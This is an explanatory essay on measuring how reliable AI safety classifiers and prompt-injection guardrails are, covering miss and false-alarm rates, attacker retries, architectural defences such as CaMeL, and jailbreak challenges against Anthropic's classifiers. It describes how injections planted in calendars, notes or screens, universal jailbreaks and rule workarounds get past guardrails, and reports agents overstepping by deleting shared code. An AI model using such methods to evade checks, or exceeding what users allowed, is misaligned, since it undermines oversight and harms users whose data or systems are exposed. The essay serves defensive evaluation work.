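# How reliable AI safety classifiers and guardrails need to be: detection rates, missed attacks and the evidence for a threshold

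## What guardrails do and how their errors are measured

A guardrail, or safety classifier, is a separate component that checks the text going into an AI model, the text coming out, or the actions the model is about to take. It can block what it checks or flag it for a closer look. Developers also train the main model to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding ways around that training, and companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon now offer guardrails as an extra layer. Some guardrails are themselves language models. Others are probes, which are much simpler classifiers that read the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer).

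Every guardrail lets some harmful cases through and stops some harmless ones. Developers can reduce one error by accepting more of the other, but nobody has found a way to eliminate both, so anyone who deploys a guardrail has to decide how many harmful cases it can acceptably miss. That number depends partly on what the guardrail is for.

### Three jobs and their adversaries

One job of guardrails is to stop users who seek dangerous help, such as help with making a weapon. The attacker here is the user, who looks for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its developer forbids. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses Constitutional Classifiers for this, and trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not help with. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation,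 which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its designers worry most about a universal jailbreak, one method that works on most or all of the forbidden questions in a field. Missed attacks tend to go unnoticed, because only the attacker knows they worked.

Guardrails also detect prompt injection, a threat that arises mostly with agents, meaning models that use tools to read email, browse the web or run commands. Here the user is the victim, and the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in something the agent will read. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), the attacker controls content such as a calendar entry, a product review or one cell of a table, but cannot change the user's request, the agent or the detector. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) points out that people chatting directly with a model are unlikely to attack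 themselves. An injection detector that screens ordinary chat therefore has almost no attacks to catch and many chances to raise a false alarm.

The remaining job is to check an agent's actions before they run, which may not involve an adversary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces the human who would otherwise approve each risky action by a coding agent. It lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Two are prompt injection and a model pursuing its own goals, though Anthropic reports that it does not currently see the latter in practice. The classifier is tuned for the other two, which are honest mistakes and overeagerness, where the agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would have allowed. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code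 on a shared server. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague request as permission for a drastic step.

A measured error rate is less trustworthy when the classifier faces an attacker rather than an overeager agent, because an attacker may look for inputs the classifier misses. Liu tested detectors only against fixed, published attacks, and so treats the detection rates as upper bounds.

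### One example for all the measures

A hypothetical chat service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its guardrail detects 95% of the harmful exchanges and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

All the usual measures come out of this table.

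- The base rate is the share of all traffic that is truly harmful: 100 in 10 million, or 0.001%.
- The detection rate (also recall, or true-positive rate) is the share of harmful cases that the guardrail flags: 95 of 100.
- The miss rate (false-negative rate) is one minus that: 5 of 100.
- The false-alarm rate (false-positive rate) is the share of harmless cases that the guardrail flags: about 10,000 of 9,999,900, or 0.1%.
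- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful: 95 of about 10,095, or 0.94%.

The false-alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% means that the guardrail flags one harmless exchange in a thousand, not that one alarm in a thousand is false. In this example, more than 99 alarms in 100 are false, because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1, and even a thousandth of them far outnumber the 95 real catches. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise precision to only 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to almost 9%.

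Real detectors show the same effect. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, calculated that the precision of an injection detector they had trained fell from 0.893 with nine harmless inputs per attack to 0.070 with 999. On *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for checking agents' behaviour in which 8.1% of test cases are harmful, a judge with 95.4% detection and 5.6% false alarms has a precision of about 60%. At the invented service's much lower base rate, the same judge would have a precision of about 0.02%.

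### The operating threshold and the ROC curve

Most guardrails produce a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the guardrail flags a case. Raising the threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. Jacob and colleagues tested this with PromptGuard, a prompt injection detector from Meta. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of the attacks in their test and flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs. They doubted that any provider would accept so many false alarms. Reducing the false alarm rate to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, which lowered detection to 12.8%.

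The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a guardrail's detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. A guardrail in use operates at one point on that curve. Jacob and colleagues recommend first deciding what share of harmless traffic it is acceptable to block, then finding the threshold that gives that false-alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues did much the same, setting thresholds so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges.

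The trade also appears when a developer chains two classifiers together. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast filter looks at each risky action, and a slower check, which reasons before it answers, re-examines whatever the filter flags. The filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real overeager ones. With the slower check added, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. (That 17% comes from only 52 recorded actions, so the true rate could lie some way from it.)

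How high a false-alarm rate can acceptably be depends on what happens to flagged cases. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' designs, the first stage sends about 10% of traffic to a stronger classifier. Refusing that much traffic would be unacceptable, but a false alarm at this stage only uses a little extra computing, and the user never notices.

### How summary scores can hide the miss rate

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the guardrail judges correctly, is the least useful of the common scores. The invented guardrail has an accuracy of 99.9%, but one that never flags anything would score 99.999% while letting all 100 harmful exchanges through. Accuracy can mislead in real evaluations too. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails that try to forecast the consequences of an agent's actions, and found that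 accuracy could stay fairly high while many risky cases went undetected, because most of the records were harmless.

The F1 score is better, since it ignores the harmless cases that the guardrail correctly lets through. It is the harmonic mean of precision P and detection rate R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 depends on the base rate because precision does. The invented guardrail has an F1 of about 0.02 on its own traffic, but with the same two error rates it would score 0.97 on a test set where 57% of cases are harmful. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 guardrails on a benchmark with that share of unsafe prompts, and calls F1 a reliable indicator of whether a guardrail's judgments are correct. The best-balanced guardrail in that comparison had an F1 of 0.91 on prompts, missing 9.58% of unsafe prompts and flagging 9.11% of safe ones. On the invented service, it would stop about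 911,000 harmless exchanges to catch 90 harmful ones.

F1 also combines two errors, missed harmful content and false alarms, that a deployer may weigh very differently. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guardrails across several fields. On legal risks, LLM Guard had an F1 of 71.0 and Meta's LlamaGuard 2 had 62.2. Someone choosing by F1 would take LLM Guard, which missed 44% of the harmful cases, over LlamaGuard 2, which missed 13%. The paper reports detection rates beside F1 but doesn't plot curves, because several commercial filters return a verdict without a score. A high F1 can also hide false alarms. One detector in *PIDS-Bench* had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data but blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts that touched on security.

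The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, does not depend on the base rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. But AUC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates instead of measuring it at one threshold, and that average includes rates at which the guardrail would flag a third or half of all harmless traffic. False-alarm rates below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of the range, so a detector that caught nothing there would lose at most 0.001 of AUC, even though a service may have to operate at those rates.

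Jacob and colleagues' results show how much room this leaves. PromptShield is their own detector, and InjecGuard is another one built for prompt injection.

| Detector | AUC | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |

One detector has a near-perfect AUC of 0.998 but misses more than a third of attacks at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. PromptGuard has a clearly higher AUC than InjecGuard, but it catches fewer attacks at a 1% false alarm rate and more at 0.1%. A deployer who needs a 0.1% rate should therefore compare detectors at that rate rather than by AUC or at 1%.

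AUC can also stay nearly the same while a guardrail's false-alarm rate changes sharply. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fixed a probe and its threshold at a target of 1% false alarms, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. In the worst of their 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in any comparison. An update that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking of cases, and therefore the AUC, but it pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold. In one comparison the false-alarm rate fell by at least half, which made the guardrail more permissive than intended.

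### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

For these reasons, several of the researchers above prefer to report the detection rate at a stated, low false-alarm rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes how well a detector ranks prompts from how well it makes allow-or-block decisions under a limit on false alarms, which is what a deployer needs. This measure compares guardrails when they block the same share of harmless prompts, and it gives the miss rate directly. It also carries over to other settings better than precision or F1. The detection rate uses only harmful cases and the false-alarm rate only harmless ones, so neither depends on the mix of cases in the test set, and readers can combine them with the base rate of their own service.

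Even at a fixed false alarm rate, detection rates depend on which cases are in the test. PIGuard, one of fifteen detectors that Liu evaluated, caught 95.1% of the injections in one benchmark and 2.1% of those in another, both at 1% false alarms. Its training data had included inputs from the first benchmark. Liu also set the detectors' thresholds on the same data used to score them, as did Jacob and colleagues. This makes the detectors look somewhat better than they are, and the researchers in both cases acknowledge that a real deployment could not do it.

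An error rate also needs a stated unit, such as a window of text, a document or a task. A detector may read a long document in many overlapping windows and flag the document if any window looks suspicious. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that with a 1% false-alarm rate per window and 402 windows in a 2,000-word document, the chance of flagging a harmless document is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰², or 98%. Errors compound similarly for agents, because one false alarm can end a task. In Liu's replay of an agent benchmark, a detector that flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks.

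### Classifier misses and system failures

The miss rate measures only the classifier's errors, while the attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal against the whole system. After a miss, the main model may still refuse the request or ignore the planted instruction, or another guardrail may stop the resulting action. *PIDS-Bench* counts an attack as successful once it gets past the detector, and Shire and Kim state that they did not measure whether harm would follow.

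Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports results for both the classifier alone and the whole system. The classifier missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had designed to defeat it, and 11% of 1,053 dangerous commands in a separate study. In a test of prompt injection against the whole system, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Little of that result is due to the classifier, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode. The protective layer made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same test, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time when OpenAI's automatic review was on.

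A system can also fail even when the classifier misses nothing. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a classifier check, so a harmful edit there would not count towards the classifier's miss rate. The separate injection probe adds a warning to what the agent reads but does not block it, so the agent can still follow an injection that the probe detected.

Some headline figures mix the two levels. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of those classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and so "blocked 95% of attacks" that might otherwise have worked. The 95% is the relative drop in the system-level success rate, (86 − 4.4) / 86. It leaves out the 14% of attacks that failed against the unguarded model, so it is a different quantity from the 95% detection rate in the invented example.

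An attacker who can retry is more likely to get through at a given miss rate, so the number of attempts also matters. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for injections in web pages, reports success on the first attempt separately from success in at least one of several attempts. The average success rate is not enough to convert one figure into the other. Anthropic's prompt-injection test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and 42 of the 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. Those successes could have come from 42 scenarios in which the attack worked once, or from as few as five in which it worked nearly every time. An attacker with ten tries would get through in 58% of scenarios in the first case and 7% in the second.

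Jailbreak tests often use another unit, the number of vulnerabilities found per attempt. For the newer Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic reports one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts by people hired to look for them. That figure measures how hard it was to find a working method, not how often the method works once found.

### Five views of an acceptable miss rate

Anthropic conceded in May 2026 that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate", so the invented service should expect some misses however good its guardrail becomes. There are five main views on whether five misses in 10 million exchanges would be acceptable.

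- Any miss that an attacker can repeat is a failure, however rare it was in testing.
- The share of attacks that get through matters less than the time, skill and money an attacker needs to find one that does.
- The acceptable miss rate follows from a tolerable level of risk, and one can work back to it from how often people attempt harm and how bad a success would be.
- A guardrail need only do better than whatever would stand in its place, which may be a distracted person clicking "approve" or nothing at all.
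- False alarms set the limit. The service can make its filter only as strict as the people behind those 10,000 wrongly flagged exchanges will put up with.

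## The view that any repeatable miss is a failure

Engineers who protect ordinary software from attackers tend to be unimpressed by detection rates. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he was "deeply suspicious" of guardrail products. Vendors almost always claim to catch about "95% of attacks", he wrote, but in web application security 95% is "very much a failing grade". He had already argued in 2022, in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, that even a defence that works 99% of the time is no good, because attackers will look for the other 1% until they find it.

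### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on websites that use databases. To look up a customer by name, a website has to send its database a command containing whatever the visitor typed. If the site pastes that text into the command unchanged, a visitor can type something that the database will run as a separate command, and may be able to read or change everything stored there.

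Developers could defend against SQL injection by filtering out suspicious input, and a good filter might stop 99% of attempts. But they don't have to rely on a filter, because parameterised queries (also called prepared statements) remove the cause. The developer writes the command in advance with a placeholder, and the database receives the visitor's text separately and treats it only as data, however it is worded. Developers sometimes forget to use parameterised queries, but then the fix is obvious and certain to work.

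Language models have no equivalent. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers can train a model to give less weight to text from a web page, or mark that text as data, but the model still has no firm boundary between commands and data. David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model.

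Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) compares guardrails to web application firewalls, which block known attacks on websites. Such firewalls are useful for software that nobody can properly repair, but they don't make it secure. Red Hat is a little more hopeful than David C about a fix inside the model. It describes an experimental technique, ASIDE, that changes how the model represents data internally so that it can distinguish data from instructions. The application specifies which text is data and which is instructions. Red Hat calls this technique promising but not yet perfect.

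Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he wrote that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". He argues that a developer who repairs ordinary code can be almost sure that the bug is gone, but one who retrains a model on a successful attack can't be sure that a variant of it will fail.

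### What retries do to a small miss rate

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability m, and that attempts are independent. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

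If every miss led to a successful attack, a guardrail with 95% detection would almost certainly fail at least once in 100 attempts. Keeping the chance of any successful attack in those 100 attempts below 1% would require each attempt to have only about a 0.01% chance of success. An attacker can make many attempts with little effort by sending the same email to thousands of people whose assistants will read it.

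But real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. A guardrail could have a 1% miss rate because one injection in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do. An attacker who has only one of the 99 could send it a thousand times without success, although the formula makes at least one success nearly certain. An attacker who finds the one that works will succeed every time, against everyone who relies on that guardrail, although the formula still gives a 1% chance for the next attempt. A classifier that always gives the same input the same score behaves much like this, so its average miss rate is a poor guide to what an attacker can do after finding a miss.

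In published tests, the outcomes of repeated attacks are correlated, so retrying helps an attacker less than it would if attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, compared with about 38% and 99% if attempts had been independent. For the later Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Independent attempts would have passed 78.6% by the eighth.

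One likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and extra attempts at the hard ones add little. The formula therefore overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed in these tests. The results are still poor by Willison's standard, because with safeguards on, attacks on Opus 4.6 had succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt.

Reuse is harder to see in such tests, because a test usually stops counting once an attack works. In August 2026 Willison discussed Anthropic's report that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against Claude Code's auto mode. Later that month he wrote about an attack on auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked about 80% of the time. A commenter pointed out, and Willison agreed, that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed planted instructions, so the result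 doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure. But an attacker with a method that works 80% of the time has no reason to care how rarely other methods work. In a few of Rehberger's runs, the agent noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but the classifier blocked its command.

### Making a missed injection harmless

If some injections will always get through, developers can still limit what those injections are able to do. Willison's simplest advice is to avoid giving an agent what he calls the lethal trifecta:

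- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker might control
- a way to communicate externally, which could carry the data to the attacker

An email assistant may have all of these, since it reads a private inbox, receives messages from anyone, and can send messages itself. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the attacker needs private data to steal, untrusted content to get instructions to the assistant, and external communication to get the data out. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts, and noted that vendors usually responded by blocking the route the data took out.

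He considers that the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI did this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. An injection can still distort ChatGPT's answer, but it has fewer ways to send data to an attacker. Willison liked the setting because its limits are deterministic and don't depend on another AI's judgment. He also inferred from it that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection.

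The trifecta describes data theft, but other attacks require less. An attacker can turn an agent that is able to delete files against its user just by getting it to read untrusted content. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the broader principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one with harmful side effects. The paper describes six ways to build agents that follow this principle.

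- Action selector: the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- Plan, then execute: the model commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted.
- Map-reduce: a separate model without tools reads each document and returns something tightly limited, such as yes or no.
- Dual LLM: a privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Willison proposed this in 2023.
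- Code, then execute: the privileged model writes its plan as a program.
- Context minimisation: the system deletes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose, so that the prompt can't influence later steps.

Several of these defenses still allow some attacks. In one example, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then email a named address. A prompt injection in the calendar can't change either step or the recipient, but it can still rewrite the body of the email.

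Google DeepMind's CaMeL goes further and tries to fix a flaw in Willison's dual-LLM design. Willison (2025) explains the flaw in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. If a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. An injection in the notes can make the model return the attacker's address instead. The plan then runs as written, but the document goes to the attacker.

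In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks those records against a policy before each tool call. The policy for email might allow sending only to trusted recipients. If an address comes from the notes and isn't already on a trusted list, the system asks the user before sending. This doesn't require a classifier to recognise the injection, but someone has to write and maintain the policies, and a user who gets too many questions may start approving everything. The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is not fully solved.

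### What the guarantees cover and cost

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own competing system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, so it may understate what CaMeL can do.

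Much of the loss in usefulness seems to come from the policies. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) repeated the tests with policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one of the models. The paper also examines the two injections counted as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation. One was a scoring error, because the agent had only quoted hotel reviews and the benchmark counted the quotation as an attack. In the other, the user had asked the agent to do what a document said, which made the document an instruction, so separating instructions from data couldn't help.

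CaMeL's guarantee also applies only to one agent at a time. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) linked three agents that each ran CaMeL, and an injection still caused the system to send job applicants' details to an outside address. Text that one agent had treated as untrusted reached the next agent as part of its instructions. Across their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with an extension that keeps untrusted data separate when agents communicate. The extension made the agents less useful, but only modestly for the strongest models.

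Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to constrain, because the same click might log in or delete data depending on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write a complete plan before seeing the screen, with branches for whatever might appear there. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add actions to the plan, but could alter the screen so that the agent took a harmful branch already in the plan. Foerster and colleagues conclude that any defence against this will be probabilistic, so the miss rate matters again for these agents.

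How much usefulness developers must give up is still uncertain. AgentDojo results may overstate how many tasks agents can complete with some defences. Meta SecAlign completed about 80% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, but only 53.4% of the less predictable tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026). But *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, a web agent that fixes its program in advance. It completed more tasks than ordinary agents, and none of the attacks in the tests succeeded. Baya's guarantee covers attempts to change which actions it takes, but not false information in the content it reads.

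Fixed rules can have holes as well. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around the rules on which web addresses Claude may open, and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the permission that allowed this. The fix is more like patching an SQL injection bug than retraining a classifier, because it closed the route regardless of how an attacker words the attack.

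### Security researchers' positions in 2026

Models have become much harder to inject since Willison called 95% a failing grade. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In June, Willison described a public challenge in which 2,000 people made 6,000 failed attempts to extract a secret from an email assistant running Opus 4.6. He accepted that developers' training seemed to be working, but he still wouldn't use such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because those failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would also fail.

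He responded similarly to the 720 failed attempts on auto mode, saying he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. Willison and Rehberger both recommend running coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed limits on files and network access. Other security specialists also regard the problem as open. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

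Part of this disagreement is about what counts as evidence. A test can show that the attacks someone tried have failed, while a sound argument from an agent's design also covers attacks that nobody has thought of. Willison asks for the second kind of evidence when the damage would be serious. He is less strict about other applications, and wrote in 2022 that 95% might be good enough for some. He also accepts that auto mode is better than constant human approval, and treats an agent's accidental damage as a separate problem from injection. When damage is accidental, no attacker is searching for the classifier's weak spots, so the case against a 1% miss rate is much weaker.

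### Users who seek dangerous knowledge

The protective designs keep a trusted user's instructions apart from untrusted content. That doesn't help against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the harm is in the answer itself. A sandbox can't help if the user only has to read the reply. A furniture shop could limit its chatbot to a fixed list of requests, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest for customer service, but a general assistant with that restriction would lose most of its purpose.

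Willison treats jailbreaks as a different problem, and his example is a model that embarrasses its vendor by giving out a napalm recipe. That makes the harm sound minor. It would be much greater if the answer helped someone make a biological weapon, one of the uses that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to prevent. Schulhoff thinks requests for help with such weapons are easier to block than attacks on agents, because a developer can train a model never to discuss a subject, whereas an email agent has to send some emails and not others. He adds that only the companies that build the models can prevent this harm, since a user refused by one company's chatbot can go straight to the underlying model.

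The argument about repeatable misses still applies to jailbreaks, because an attacker can retry and can keep using a universal jailbreak once it is found. But the developer can't make a miss harmless, because the harm comes from the answer the guardrail lets through. Anyone who holds jailbreak guardrails to the failing-grade standard therefore has to conclude either that nobody should offer a general assistant with dangerous knowledge or that some miss rate is acceptable.

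## The view that attacker effort matters more than the miss rate

The people who build and test jailbreak guardrails generally expect some attacks to get through. They want to know how much time and skill an attacker needs to find a useful one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 2026), the company tried to make jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model either narrow or very difficult to produce, but thought someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

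On this view, a guardrail that misses 5% of attacks could be better than one that misses 1%, if the 5% are scattered successes that attackers would find hard to reuse and the 1% all come from one method that works on every question.

### Why one miss may be worth little

In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies explains why universal jailbreaks get most of the attention. He leads the team that attacks companies' safeguards at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The team worries about harmful projects that take many exchanges with a model, which are a much bigger problem than getting a model to write something toxic once. For these projects, an attacker needs a method that keeps producing accurate answers.

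Suppose that a project needs answers to eight forbidden questions, and that each attempt at a question succeeds 4.4% of the time, as jailbreaks did against Anthropic's first classifiers. If attempts were independent and the attacker could retry, getting all eight answers would take 8 / 0.044, or about 182 attempts on average, which someone could make in an afternoon. The chance of getting every answer on the first try is 0.044⁸, or about one in 70 billion, but that figure makes the guardrail look far better than it is because it ignores retries.

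The case for discounting isolated misses therefore depends on two other obstacles for this attacker, both of which a universal jailbreak removes. One of the eight questions may be much harder than the others and hold up the whole project. The attacker will also fail about 174 times, and a company that watches for accounts that repeatedly trigger its classifiers may close this account long before the attacker finishes.

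Answers obtained through a jailbreak may also be worse than the model's normal ones. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on PhD-level science questions while applying two attacks similar to some that had beaten Anthropic's older classifiers. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Errors at that rate would ruin most multi-step projects. The researchers didn't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that lowers accuracy less.

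### The 2025 study and its public challenge

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two versions of the first system. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing to be practical.

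Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing power and tested it on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, where the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The system added 23.7% to the computing power required.

A 4.4% miss rate is poor by a security engineer's standard. Anthropic argued that the jailbreaks that get past the classifiers take far more effort to find. It tested this in February 2025 with a week-long public challenge in which anyone could try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who passed at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge and held more than 300,000 chats.

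Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline one, which needed parts of the answer to the last question supplied in advance. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions with jailbreaks that Anthropic did not count as universal. This is a difficulty for the view because it means a persistent attacker can sometimes collect a full set of answers without one universal method.

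### Counting serious vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems and needed a measure that accounted for how much testing each had received. They again paid outsiders to attack the systems, this time with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and graded the results as follows.

1. A model without safeguards answers each question, which shows how much detail an attacker could hope for.
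2. A language model turns those answers into a marking scheme, a list of key points for each question.
3. An answer obtained by a jailbreak counts as harmful if it scores at least half of what the unguarded model scored.
4. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

The vulnerability discovery rate is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities divided by the number of queries testers submitted. The researchers counted only queries from users whom the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes.

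| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The first-generation system checks the user's input and the model's output separately. The exchange classifier checks each output together with the input that produced it. This change cut the discovery rate by more than half but cost 50% more to run. The two-stage system is much cheaper because the stronger classifier runs only on what a smaller one has flagged. In the final system, a probe screens traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second stage, where the probe and a separate classifier are used together to make the decision.

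The testers also reported how long their attacks took to develop. The four attacks that got the first-generation system to answer every question took an average of 27 hours, and the one that did so on the exchange classifier took 100. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the final system took 30. The final system had the lowest discovery rate, but its one successful tester needed less than a third of the time spent on the best attack on the exchange classifier.

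Thirty hours is also only the time spent by the person who succeeded. All the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The 30 hours are a better guide to how long a lucky or talented attacker needs, while the 1,736 hours are closer to what a typical attacker should expect to spend. That is roughly a year of full-time work for one person, which is a lot for a lone amateur but very little for a government.

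Anthropic ran the final system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 2025, without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries, which would mean about 5,000 flags in the invented service's 10 million exchanges. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to computation and that its refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's 0.38%. But most of that drop doesn't seem to come from the new design, because the rebuilt first-generation system refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The two-stage system refused 0.036%, even less than the final one.

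### How far to trust the discovery rate

The counts are too small to rank the last three systems confidently. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 queries would have revealed 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one is weak evidence of an improvement.

A query is also a small unit of effort. The testers of the final system submitted about 114 queries per hour of work, so most can't have been carefully developed new attacks. A tester who sends thousands of near-copies of a failed attack lowers the discovery rate without making the system safer.

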